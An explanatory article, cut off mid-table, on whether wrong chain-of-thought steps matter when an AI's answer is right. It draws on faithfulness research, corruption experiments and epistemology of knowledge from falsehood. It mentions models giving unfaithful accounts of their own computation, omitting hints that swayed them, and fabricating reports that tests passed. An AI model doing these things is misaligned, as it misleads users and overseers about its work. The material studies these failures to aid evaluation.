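# Does a wrong reasoning step matter if an AI's final answer is unchanged?

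## What it means for a reasoning step to be wrong

A calculation can contain a wrong step and still end at the right answer. In the usual schoolroom example, a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The step is invalid because the sixes are digits, not common factors, and the same step turns 13/39 into 1/9 when the value is 1/3. Maxwell (1959), in *Fallacies in Mathematics*, used the word "howler" for an error that "leads innocently to a correct result", and gave 16/64 as an example. Striking out a shared digit rarely gives the right value. Apart from trivial cases like 10/20, MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four fractions below one with a two-digit numerator and denominator where this works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

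AI language models raise the same issue, because many of them write out reasoning before they answer, and some of the steps are invalid or made up even when the answer is right. Someone who has already confirmed the answer learns nothing more about it from a bad step. But they might learn how the model reached the answer, and how far to trust the model on a problem whose answer nobody has checked. The pupil's struck-out sixes are good evidence that the pupil will get 13/39 wrong. A language model's bad step is weaker evidence of future mistakes, because the written step may not have influenced the answer.

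### Reasoning traces and the models that write them

In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) divide a model's worked solution into the query (the question plus any accompanying documents), the reasoning trace, and the answer. The trace, also called the "chain of thought", is the text between the question and the final answer.

Language models have been prompted to write out their reasoning since 2022, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Researchers found that year that the models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning or just told them to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its reasoning without such a prompt. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic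 do not publish the raw text, or trace, of their models' reasoning, so outsiders may see only a rewritten summary, as they did with the geometry proof that an OpenAI model produced in May 2026. An error in the summary may not have been in the trace.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running a pass of computation over all the text so far, including the question, any documents, and what it has already written. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass has a fixed depth, so it cannot in general carry out a search that takes more stages on harder inputs. Writing down partial results can help because the model can use them in later passes and continue for as many steps as the problem needs.

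A model doesn't have to use the reasoning steps it has written. The question is still in the input, and a model that can answer directly from the question may do so regardless of what it wrote in between. Earlier text can influence later text, but only an experiment can show how much it did in a given case.

### Valid, grounded, faithful, load-bearing

People who call a step "wrong" or "bad" may have any of four different properties in mind.

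A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. In Lee and Hockenmaier's example, a trace has already stated that Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and died at the age of 76. It follows that he died in 1955, so a step that gives 1965 is invalid.

Validity is about inference, while groundedness is about whether a step's factual claims have support in the source material or in something that really happened. If a document in the query gives 1955 as the year of death, then "1965" is ungrounded no matter what the earlier steps contain. A trace that misreads the birth year as 1889 and adds 76 to get 1965 has drawn a valid inference from an ungrounded premise. The most extreme ungrounded steps are fabricated, such as a line stating that all the software tests passed when the model never ran any.

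A faithful trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, even if that computation was flawed. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. That method is valid, but it was an unfaithful account of what the model had done. This was an explanation after the fact rather than a trace, but a trace can be unfaithful in the same way. The pupil's "cancel the sixes" for 16/64 is the reverse case, an accurate record of an invalid procedure. Because a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be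 incorrect, Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness and correctness as separate properties.

Finally, a step is load-bearing if removing or altering it would change the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace for √144 that contains the line "144 = 12 × 12". The line is true and relevant, but the model still outputs 12 without it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, call steps that don't affect the answer "decorative". One of their examples is a self-check, in which a model reviews its own work. They altered numbers in the earlier steps, left a correct self-check after them, and asked the model for its answer. In one case the model followed the check and gave the right answer, but in another it gave a wrong answer despite the check.

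Load-bearing and faithful are similar but distinct properties, because a step can affect the answer while the trace leaves out something else that also affected it. Suppose a prompt contains a hint and the model's answer depends on both the hint and the written steps. The steps are load-bearing, but the trace is not faithful if it doesn't mention the hint. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) claim only to measure how tightly the written text constrains what comes next.

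The effect of altering a step even depends on how it is altered. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small models chains of lookups among invented words, where a model might write "Step 2: Grunkum" on the way to its answer. They changed the step in two ways: by replacing the written word, and by leaving the word alone but swapping in the internal activations from a run in which the step had come out differently. For the larger of their two models, editing the text changed the answer as predicted in 88% of cases, and swapping the activations did so in 77%. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because a visible edit leaves a transcript that contradicts the source facts, and the model may be reacting to that contradiction.

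Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently, especially "faithful". Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most often means consistent with the query and the previous steps, or in other words both grounded and valid. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be procedurally correct and to accurately reflect the model's decision process, so an honest record of the 16/64 error would not meet their definition. A headline about "unfaithful reasoning" can therefore mean that the text was false, that it was illogical, or that it did not reflect how the model got its answer.

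### Two meanings of "the answer is unchanged"

Researchers and commentators say that a wrong step did not change the answer when describing two findings that support different conclusions. In the first, an experimenter alters a step in a finished reasoning trace, and the model still gives the same answer. In the second, the model makes a mistake of its own and still gives the right answer.

Jia and Mu start from solutions that reached the right answer, corrupt one step (for example, by turning a 2 into a 7 or inserting a confident claim for the wrong option), cut off everything after it, and have the model continue from there. They sort the results into three outcomes: the model continues with the correct reasoning as though the bad step were not there, it points out the error in writing and fixes it, or it follows the bad step to a wrong answer. Such experiments, called corruption tests,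 show whether the answer depended on the step. The original answer need not be right, because the test compares the model's new answer with its original one. Zhao and colleagues base their score on this comparison.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues study errors that models make on their own. They chose not to plant errors because "an inserted flaw need not resemble the errors models actually make". They collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions, and had physicists and other models look for the first false step. Some solutions reached the correct answer despite a real error in an earlier step.

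Wrong steps also differ in whether an experimenter or the model introduced them, even though the resulting traces could be identical word for word. For example, a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 has a hypotenuse of 13 and a perimeter of 30. Suppose a trace gives the hypotenuse as 16 but the perimeter, correctly, as 30. If an experimenter changed the 13 to a 16, the model had already found the right value once, so it is not very surprising that it could find it again. If the model wrote 16 itself, something in its own processing went wrong at that point, and something else corrected it.

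Corruption tests and most tests of whether a trace reflects the computation provide evidence about the effect of edits. Audits of ordinary outputs, the marking of proofs, and studies of whether graders can spot a wrong step before a correct answer provide evidence about mistakes a model makes unaided. Comparisons of training rewards also concern unaided mistakes, because a reward based only on the answer gives full credit for a correct answer even when the reasoning contains a glaring mistake. Experiments that train models on wrong steps don't fit neatly into either group, because the errors are in the training data and the question is what the model learns from them.

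### How a right answer can follow a wrong step

In the simplest case, a wrong step leaves the answer unchanged because the answer never used it. In one of the physics questions, a model had to find the amplitude of a wave after it passes through a slab of material. The model made a false claim about the wave's phase, but the phase was not part of the question and the amplitude did not depend on it.

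A later step may also correct the error, either openly or without comment. Yeadon and colleagues describe a solution in quantum information theory in which the model gave a quantity called the Choi rank as one, calculated several steps later that it was not, and went back to the correct bound. Barez and colleagues cite a trace that gives a hypotenuse as 16 and later, without comment, adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "hidden self-correction" for cases where an inserted error is never corrected in the trace but the final answer is still right.

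Two errors can cancel. In another of the physics solutions, the model used the same wrong factor in both halves of a calculation. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so combining the halves squared it to 1, and it had no effect on the result.

The answer may also have come from somewhere other than the written reasoning. The model may have recalled it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that jump to a correct answer from reasoning that does not lead there. When the researchers made models answer without written reasoning, the right answer was often among the top candidates, especially for the problems with such jumps. They consider memorised training data a likely contributor. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, includes milder cases in which a model uses general knowledge instead of the document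 and the two happen to agree. The model may also have computed the answer by another internal route. Barez and colleagues review evidence that language models often use several routes in parallel, so they can still reach the answer when one is blocked.

In the remaining cases, the model reached the right answer by luck. One question was whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the frequency goes down because of the added mass. Another question was how many values in a certain series are below 14. The model wrongly took two of them to be exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was right because both are below 14. Bad reasoning can often still lead to the right answer when a question has few possible answers or involves a threshold. The pupil's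 16/64 was also luck, because the answer depended on the wrong step and nothing corrected it.

These routes overlap, and the text of a trace often doesn't show which one a model took. For example, saying that the answer never used a step and saying that the model computed the answer elsewhere can describe the same event. Jia and Mu had a language model classify the cases in which the answer stayed right after an edit. Depending on how the instructions were worded, it classified between 4% and 89% of them as silent bypass. Measuring how often each route occurs in ordinary outputs is a separate problem, and it is harder than the examples might suggest.

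### Outcome grading and process grading

Outcome grading scores only the final answer, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. Process grading scores the steps that lead to it. When developers use these scores to train a model, the scores are called outcome rewards and process rewards. If a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s, an outcome grader gives it full marks, but a process grader should not, because the step is invalid.

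Process grading needs a rule for what counts as a wrong step, whereas outcome grading needs only an answer key, and reasonable people could write that rule differently. Yeadon and colleagues counted the earliest step that commits to a false claim, whether or not anything later depended on it. If step 2 misstates the height from which an object falls and an unrelated slip in step 7 ruins the answer, the error is at step 2. Neither a missing justification nor trying an approach and dropping it counted as an error, but a false statement made during an abandoned attempt did. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks wherever the subject allows them, such as redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker, or replaying the actions a model claims to have taken.

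Some step-by-step scores look like process grading but actually grade outcomes. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish a step's validity from its utility, which one can estimate as the chance of reaching the correct answer from that step. Utility is easy to measure because it requires only the answer key and many attempts at finishing the solution, and developers train step-scoring models on it. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it scores well on utility because it gives the correct answer, 1/4.

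## When a false step undermines a conclusion, and when it does not

### The chain and the direct path

A model can base its answer on its written reasoning, on the question directly, or on both. A false step in the written reasoning can affect the answer only if the model relies on that reasoning. If the model relied on nothing else, as the simplest picture assumes, everything it used would have to pass through the written words, so a false step would put the answer at risk.

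Researchers have often tested whether a model's answer depends only on the text of its reasoning trace, and called the trace unfaithful if it doesn't. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that this dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trace to reflect the real computation ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). It is not necessary because, on an easy question, a model may work out the answer before it writes anything. That early computation then produces both the trace and the answer, so the trace can describe it accurately even if altering the trace would not change the answer. The dependence is not sufficient because the answer could depend on the trace in a way no reader can see. For example, a trace might appear to argue for A because of B while its wording encodes some other reason, C.

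The first half of this argument holds for easy questions, although a shared origin makes an accurate transcript possible without guaranteeing one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 by one method and then described another. The argument also weakens as problems get harder, because a model has to use the text to carry out a computation too long for a single pass. nostalgebraist accepts this and gives it as a reason to read traces rather than dismiss them.

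A model's written reasoning can determine its answer and still omit what influenced that reasoning, even without a secret code. This happens if a hint in the prompt leads the model to write an argument that never mentions the hint, and the answer then depends on that argument alone.

To show how corruption tests can mislead, nostalgebraist imagines a psychology experiment. The experimenter asks which language most people in Paris speak, then uses a machine to make the subject say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The experimenter switches the machine off just before the last word. If the subject then says "French", the answer is right, but the experimenter records it as unfaithful because it doesn't follow from the words before it.

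This is a fair complaint about easy questions. A model that overrides a planted error has not thereby shown that its own traces are unreliable. It has less force for hard questions, because a person forced to misstate a figure halfway through a long multiplication has no "French" to fall back on. (nostalgebraist later withdrew the post's account of one experiment, by Turpin and colleagues, but the argument about chains doesn't rest on it.)

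The causal picture helps determine whether a false step contributed to an answer. Whether anyone should believe an answer reached through a false step is a separate question, which philosophers have debated for decades in the case of people.

### The miscounted audience

In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have good reasons for a true belief and still don't seem to know it. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. His conclusion is true by luck, since he inferred it from the false belief that Jones would get the job. Many philosophers thought this false belief was why Smith lacked knowledge. On Gilbert Harman's version of this view, reasoning cannot give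 knowledge if it essentially involves a false premise or a false intermediate conclusion. Ball and Blome-Tillmann defend Harman's version in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*.

Ted Warfield challenged the rule in 2005 with an example of a miscount. Warfield counts 53 people at a talk and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52 people, because one changed seats and Warfield counted them twice. Yet it seems clear that Warfield knows there are enough handouts. In a second case, Warfield's watch reads 2:58 when the time is 2:56, and Warfield correctly concludes that there is still time to get to a 7 p.m. meeting. Warfield took such cases to show that people can gain knowledge from a falsehood.

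Peter Klein tried to explain how a false belief can lead to knowledge in "Useful False Beliefs" (2008). In one of his examples, a person remembers a secretary telling them on Friday about an appointment on Monday. The appointment is real, but the secretary mentioned it on Thursday. Rodrigues (2017), in *Revisiting knowledge from Falsehood*, sets out Klein's conditions for a useful falsehood. The person must have good reason for the false belief, which must both support the conclusion and be essential in causing it. The false belief must also entail some truth that supports the conclusion, and the evidence for the false belief must support that truth as well. "The secretary told me on Friday" entails "the secretary told me", which is true and is reason enough to expect the appointment. The person need not have reasoned through the weaker statement. Klein calls that unused reasoning "the path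 not taken" and holds that its existence is enough to make the person's actual reasoning acceptable. Elgin (2019), in *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods*, reads Klein as holding that relying on the falsehood is still a defect, though not a fatal one.

The main reply is that the conclusion rests on a true belief close to the false one. Ball and Blome-Tillmann argue that Warfield also believes, without spelling it out, that there are about 53 people in the room, and that the conclusion comes from this belief. As evidence, they imagine that someone who has counted the room fifteen times tells Warfield that the number is certainly not 53. Warfield would not start worrying about the handouts, so his conclusion did not depend on the belief that there were exactly 53 people.

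Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, gives a similar account of the watch and shows that it depends on what the owner has reason to believe. Most people have reason to think that a watch that isn't exactly right is nearly right. But suppose the watch sets itself by radio signal, and its owner has no idea what it does when the signal fails. If this owner learned that the time was not exactly 2:58, they would have no reason to think it was near three o'clock. Montminy concludes that this owner doesn't know there is time to get to the meeting, even though the watch is only two minutes off.

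Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, do not rely on the unspoken belief about the room. Warfield knows that the count came to 53, which is true even though the count was wrong, and he knows that such counts are off by about five at most. Together, these facts imply that the audience is well below 100. Their version explains most clearly why the miscount is harmless, because it shows that the possible error is much smaller than the gap between 53 and 100.

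The dispute is still open. Schnee, in *There Is No Knowledge from Falsehood*, argues that in every supposed example either the falsehood contributes nothing or the person lacks knowledge. Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood*, defends Warfield's cases against both Schnee and Montminy. Rodrigues poses a dilemma for Klein. If the person already believes the nearby truth and it is enough to support the conclusion, the false belief contributes nothing. If the person doesn't believe that truth, it is hard to see how the truth could help.

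Borchert, Comesaña and Kearl, in *Knowledge from Blindspots*, describe a case of knowledge inferred from a false premise that they think no nearby truth could replace. A lecturer persuades a student that there is an external world but that the student doesn't know it, and the student infers that there is an external world. The student can know this conclusion only if the premise is false, since part of the premise is that the student doesn't know it. The example works only if a person can reasonably believe something they could not possibly know, and steps of that kind must be rare in worked solutions.

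### Replacing the false step with a true one

Klein and most of the critics disagree about whether the false belief deserves any credit, but they agree that the handout conclusion has good support, and they explain that support by a truth close to the false belief. This suggests testing a false step in any piece of reasoning by asking whether the conclusion would still have support if the closest true step replaced it.

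Suppose an AI is asked whether a van with a load limit of 2,000 kg can carry 30 crates of 48 kg each. Its trace gives the total as 1,400 kg, and it answers yes. The correct total is 1,440 kg, so the answer is still yes, and correcting the arithmetic is enough to repair the argument. If the limit were 1,420 kg, the same error would produce a wrong answer. The pupil who cancelled the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 needs a different argument, because the closest true step is that the sixes don't cancel, and that doesn't support 1/4.

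The replacement test needs no access to the model, unlike a corruption test, so a grader can apply it by hand. The philosophers' counterexamples show where it requires some care.

First, the replacement has to come from information the reasoner already had. Warfield describes someone who sees what looks like a dog in the yard and infers that there is an animal there. The "dog" is a toy, but a real squirrel is hidden behind the brush. "There is a dog or a squirrel in the yard" is true, follows from the false belief and supports the conclusion, so someone applying the test carelessly would pass this case. But the person had no evidence about squirrels. The proper correction is "there is a toy dog in the yard", which gives no reason to expect an animal.

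The test should also keep everything else fixed. E. J. Coffman proposed a similar condition, that the conclusion would still be knowledge if the person had based it on the nearby truth. Branden Fitelson answered with a story in which Fitelson reads the time from a slightly slow watch and correctly concludes that there is time to get to a meeting. If Fitelson had settled for an approximate time, Fitelson would have looked at a clock tower instead, and its clock had stopped. Montminy accepts this as a counterexample to Coffman's wording, but points out that what might have happened with another clock doesn't weaken the evidence Fitelson actually had. For a trace, this means correcting the step and keeping the rest, without imagining what else the model might have written.

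The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it undermines the conclusion. Bernecker (2022), in *Knowledge from Falsehood and Truth-Closeness*, modifies Gettier's story so that Smith infers only that the man who will get the job has nine, ten or eleven coins. Jones has ten coins and Smith, who gets the job, has nine, so the difference is a single coin, but Smith's conclusion is still true only by luck. The replacement test gives the right result here, because the true step is "Smith will get the job" and nobody has counted Smith's coins. Bernecker's wider objection, that there is no single correct measure of which truth is closest, is harder to answer. The correction is obvious for an arithmetic slip or a misquoted date, but a badly chosen theorem may have several possible replacements, and careful graders could disagree about which is closest.

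A conclusion can also pass the test even when the reasoning behind it was very bad. Ball and Blome-Tillmann describe Bill, who is packing for Toronto in March and finds that the average low is −5 °C. He misremembers the formula for converting this to Fahrenheit, then mistypes the numbers, gets 18 °F, and decides to take a winter coat. If he had typed the numbers correctly, the wrong formula would have given 49 °F and he would have left the coat at home. Bill doesn't know that the coat is necessary, because his two mistakes just happened to offset each other. His conclusion still passes the test because replacing 18 °F with the true figure leaves the case for the coat just as strong.

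Their posted draft accidentally provides a second example. It gives 15 °F as the correct conversion of −5 °C, which is actually 23 °F. The error doesn't undermine the conclusion, because Toronto is below freezing either way.

### A wrong step as evidence about an unchecked answer

The replacement test requires finding the true step and following it through to the end. If the other steps are sound, this checks the answer. Often a reader notices only that something is wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this should lower the reader's confidence.

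Here is an illustration with invented figures. A model gets 80% of its answers right. A flawed step appears in 30% of the traces that lead to right answers and in 80% of those that lead to wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Flawed trace | Clean trace | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Wrong answer | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Share right | 60% | 93% | 80% |

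In symbols, the two results are:

P(right | flawed) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60

P(right | clean) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.60 ≈ 0.93

So a reader who started at 80% should drop to 60% on finding a flawed step and rise to 93% on finding none. Even with a flawed step, the answer is still more likely right than wrong. Someone who threw out every answer with a flawed trace would lose 240 right answers to get rid of 160 wrong ones. That might be sensible for drug doses, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but wasteful for crossword clues.

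The result depends on how much more often flaws accompany wrong answers than right ones. In the illustration, the odds of a right answer start at 4 to 1. A flaw multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, giving 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If flaws were equally common in both groups, the multiplier would be 1 and finding a flaw would leave the probability at 80%. The reader therefore needs to know how often bad steps accompany wrong answers as well as right ones.

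The figures in the table are for a reader who spots every flaw. Suppose the reader catches only half of them, equally often in both groups, and never objects to a sound step. The reader now flags 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so a flagged answer still has a 60% chance of being right. The unflagged answers now include 680 right and 120 wrong, so an unflagged answer's chance of being right falls from 93% to 85%. Missing flaws at the same rate in both groups therefore makes the absence of a flag weaker evidence that an answer is right, but a flaw the reader does find is as strong a warning as before.

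If someone confirms the answer by a method that doesn't use the trace, such as substituting a solution back into the equation, only the top row of the table is left. That row holds the 240 right answers with flawed traces and the 560 with clean ones, so the flaw no longer affects whether to believe the answer. In the formula, the prior probability becomes 1 and so does the result, whatever the flaw rates are.

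Checking the answer can make up for a flawed trace only if the check is reliable and independent. If a check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, whether or not the trace is flawed, an answer that passes is about 97% likely to be right with a flawed trace and over 99% with a clean one. Asking the same model again would be a worse check, because it might repeat its mistake.

### Reasons to care after the answer has been checked

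A wrong step can matter even when the answer is certain, because it may be evidence about the method the reasoner will use on other problems. The coat was the right choice, but if Bill uses the same formula again and types carefully, the next answer could be badly wrong. Warfield's miscount is much less concerning, because nothing suggests that Warfield will count someone twice at the next talk.

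For a language model, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the false step helped produce the answer. If it did, the model may well make the same mistake again. If the model reached the answer directly, without relying on that step, the step shows less about how it solved this problem. The mistake could still matter, because on a harder problem that the model can't answer directly, it may have to rely on steps of the same quality.

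The second reason is that people who read the trace may reuse a false step for another purpose. Someone who sees the van calculation may copy down 1,400 kg and use it to choose a smaller van with a limit of 1,420 kg. Confirming that the first van could take the load didn't confirm that figure. A yes-or-no answer gives especially weak protection against this mistake, because many false figures are compatible with the same correct "yes". In Klein's appointment example, the meeting on Monday is real, but anyone who used the same recollection to work out whether the secretary was in the office on Friday could be misled.

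One can object that a trace is scratch work, which nobody should expect to be correct or readable. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers typically train reasoning models by checking the final answer, which puts no direct pressure on the text before it and doesn't guarantee that the text is correct. The text looks like a person's rough notes, including "hmm" and "aha", but this is poor evidence that it works like them. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but when a model produces the word, they argue, the only difference on its next pass is one more token of input. Treating such text as an explanation gives users false confidence in the answer.

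Kambhampati and colleagues agree with nostalgebraist that writing the extra text improves models' performance, but disagree about whether a reader can learn much from it. nostalgebraist's best argument is that a long computation has to pass through the text, and that models don't by default get the same benefit from writing a row of dots. This shows that the choice of words affects performance, but not that the words help by meaning what an English reader takes them to mean.

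If nobody relies on a raw trace and someone has checked the answer by other means, the scratch-work view is right that a false step does no harm. The view is less convincing when the answer is unchecked. A flawed step can be a warning sign even if the trace was never meant to explain anything, just as a doctor can learn about the lungs from a cough. Kambhampati and colleagues would reply that people merely assume a strong correlation between correct traces and correct answers. If they are right, the multiplier in the Bayes calculation is close to 1, but settling that requires measured error rates.

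The view fails when someone offers the steps as the reason to accept the answer, as in a proof. It also doesn't cover statements and actions that have effects outside the trace. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves exclude tool calls, in which a model runs a program or queries a database, because these have a meaning outside the model. A fabricated report that software passed its tests may lead a user to release it. Even if the code works, the user will have released it untested.

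## Experiments that insert an error and watch the answer

When an experimenter inserts an error into a step of a model's reasoning, the model keeps the right answer almost every time in some tests and almost never in others. Much of the difference comes from what the experimenter asks the model to do after the edit and where the reasoning states its answer.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

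Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tried four kinds of edit, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and a chat model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). The traces were short, averaging four sentences.

One test cut the reasoning trace off after each sentence in turn and recorded the model's answer at each point. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to introduce a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. The second model changed the 24% to 20%, and the original model then calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

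Lanham and colleagues observe that the model often picks the option closest to its result, and they give this case as an example. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is, so if the model had picked the closest option, it would have followed the false step and still given its original answer.

The researchers scored each edit on each question set. The score is 0 if the edit never changes the answer, and it is higher the more often the edit does.

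| Question set | Right without a trace | Right with a trace | Score for cutting | Score for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
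| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The same model depended heavily on its reasoning trace for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. The scores for added mistakes are probably a little too low, because Lanham and colleagues estimate only that at least 80% of the inserted sentences contained a plausible mistake. If an inserted sentence was a harmless rewording and the answer stayed the same, the test would wrongly count it as a mistake that had no effect.

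The other two edits tested whether the trace helped for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing the whole trace with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the start of the trace made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence, at least for this model, against the possibility nostalgebraist raised that the wording hides a message.

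Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. They describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but a simpler description is that it could answer more of the questions straight away. They accept that a trace may still be faithful even if the model writes it after settling on a conclusion.

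### Stating an answer or resuming the reasoning

Lanham et al. ran two tests of whether a model's answer changes when its reasoning is edited. In one, they cut the reasoning short, and the model had to answer immediately. In the other, they added a mistake, and the model wrote the rest of the reasoning before answering.

A model that only states an answer has to take it from the existing text or work it out without writing anything more, while a model that resumes its reasoning can redo a calculation or point out the error. In an example from *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024), the trace multiplies three spiders by eight legs and gets 22. A model that resumes from there can write that it made a mistake and correct the total to 24. The right answer then shows that the model can repair the error, and the model may have read the false step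 closely.

The kind of edit also matters. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) remove one sentence at a time and check whether the answer changes. Removing a sentence leaves a gap for the model to fill, but it doesn't introduce a false statement that the model could detect or follow.

### Which errors models recover from

When models continue a solution that contains an error, small ones are much more likely to follow the error. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and had them finish. In one version, an equation in those steps had the wrong result. Ministral 3B then fell from 80% correct to 22%, and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 percentage points and GPT-5.2 lost 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini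 3 Flash lost none.

Aravindan and Kejriwal tried four other edits, and some of them lowered accuracy without making any step invalid. Converting a correct result into different units, such as 240 minutes into 14,400 seconds, lowered accuracy the most, by about 9 points on average. Some of that drop may come from the marking, since many of the questions don't specify the unit for the answer. Accuracy fell by about 2 points when steps were left out, less than 1 when irrelevant remarks were added, and about 3 when a false equation was added and attributed to the problem's author. In one of the false-equation cases, the model never used the equation, but it reinterpreted a question about daily squats and answered 60 instead of 45.

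Yee and colleagues studied which errors models recover from most easily. They collected correct solutions with valid reasoning from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed a number in each, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They also checked by hand that each error would have changed the final answer if the model had carried it through, so a right answer couldn't mean that the number was irrelevant.

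When the error was in copying a number that appeared correctly earlier in the text, GPT-4 recovered 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the problem set. When the error was in a newly calculated number, it recovered 74% to 79% of the time. If the wrong result then appeared a second time, recovery fell to between 26% and 54%. In one such example, the trace gives 31 + 6 as 38 and then repeats 38 as Raymond's current age. The arithmetic is no harder to check than before, but the text now states the wrong age twice and never gives the right one.

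On every problem set, replacing ten letters at random in the text before the error raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate from 62–70% to at least 98%, even though the typos contained no information about the right number. Yee and colleagues had expected the typos to make the model more alert to mistakes, and the result fits that explanation. It also means that a clumsy edit can make a model look less dependent on its trace than a clean one would.

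Reasoning models recover more reliably still. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They edited each model's own traces for 600 competition mathematics problems, at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through. There were seven edits:

- a correct step written by another model
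- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a made-up mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about something else.

Each model wrote eight continuations of every edited trace and passed if at least five reached the right answer. Most models passed on nearly every problem, whatever the edit. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early edits did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy with up to five wrong steps inserted at different places in the same trace.

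Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had already solved, so all were within the models' reach. It is also unclear how wrong the inserted steps were. One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. (It is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) In the paper's example of a wrong step, the new number equals both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original. This is correct, so a right answer after it doesn't show that a model can recover from an error. But the models did about as well with made-up facts, and the paper's example of a made-up fact is plainly false.

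In another experiment, they edited a trace 30% of the way through and had a different model continue it. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, had a pass rate of 97% when it continued the smallest model's traces and 99% when it continued its own. The smallest model had a pass rate of 67% with QwQ-32B's traces and 65% with its own. Recovery depended far more on the ability of the model continuing the trace than on the quality of the reasoning it inherited. An unchanged answer in this kind of test is therefore largely a sign that the model can solve the problem.

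### Open and silent repair

The recovery rate doesn't show how a model recovered. Yee and colleagues had annotators read the continuations and record whether each repair was visible. They counted a repair as open if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation, or stated the right value straight after the wrong one. In a silent repair, the model writes, for example, "22 legs" and then concludes that there are 24, with no intelligible correction in between. The table gives their results on GSM8K for errors that added 1 or 101 to the correct number.

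| Model | Open, error of 1 | Silent, error of 1 | Open, error of 101 | Silent, error of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 28% | 81% | 17% |
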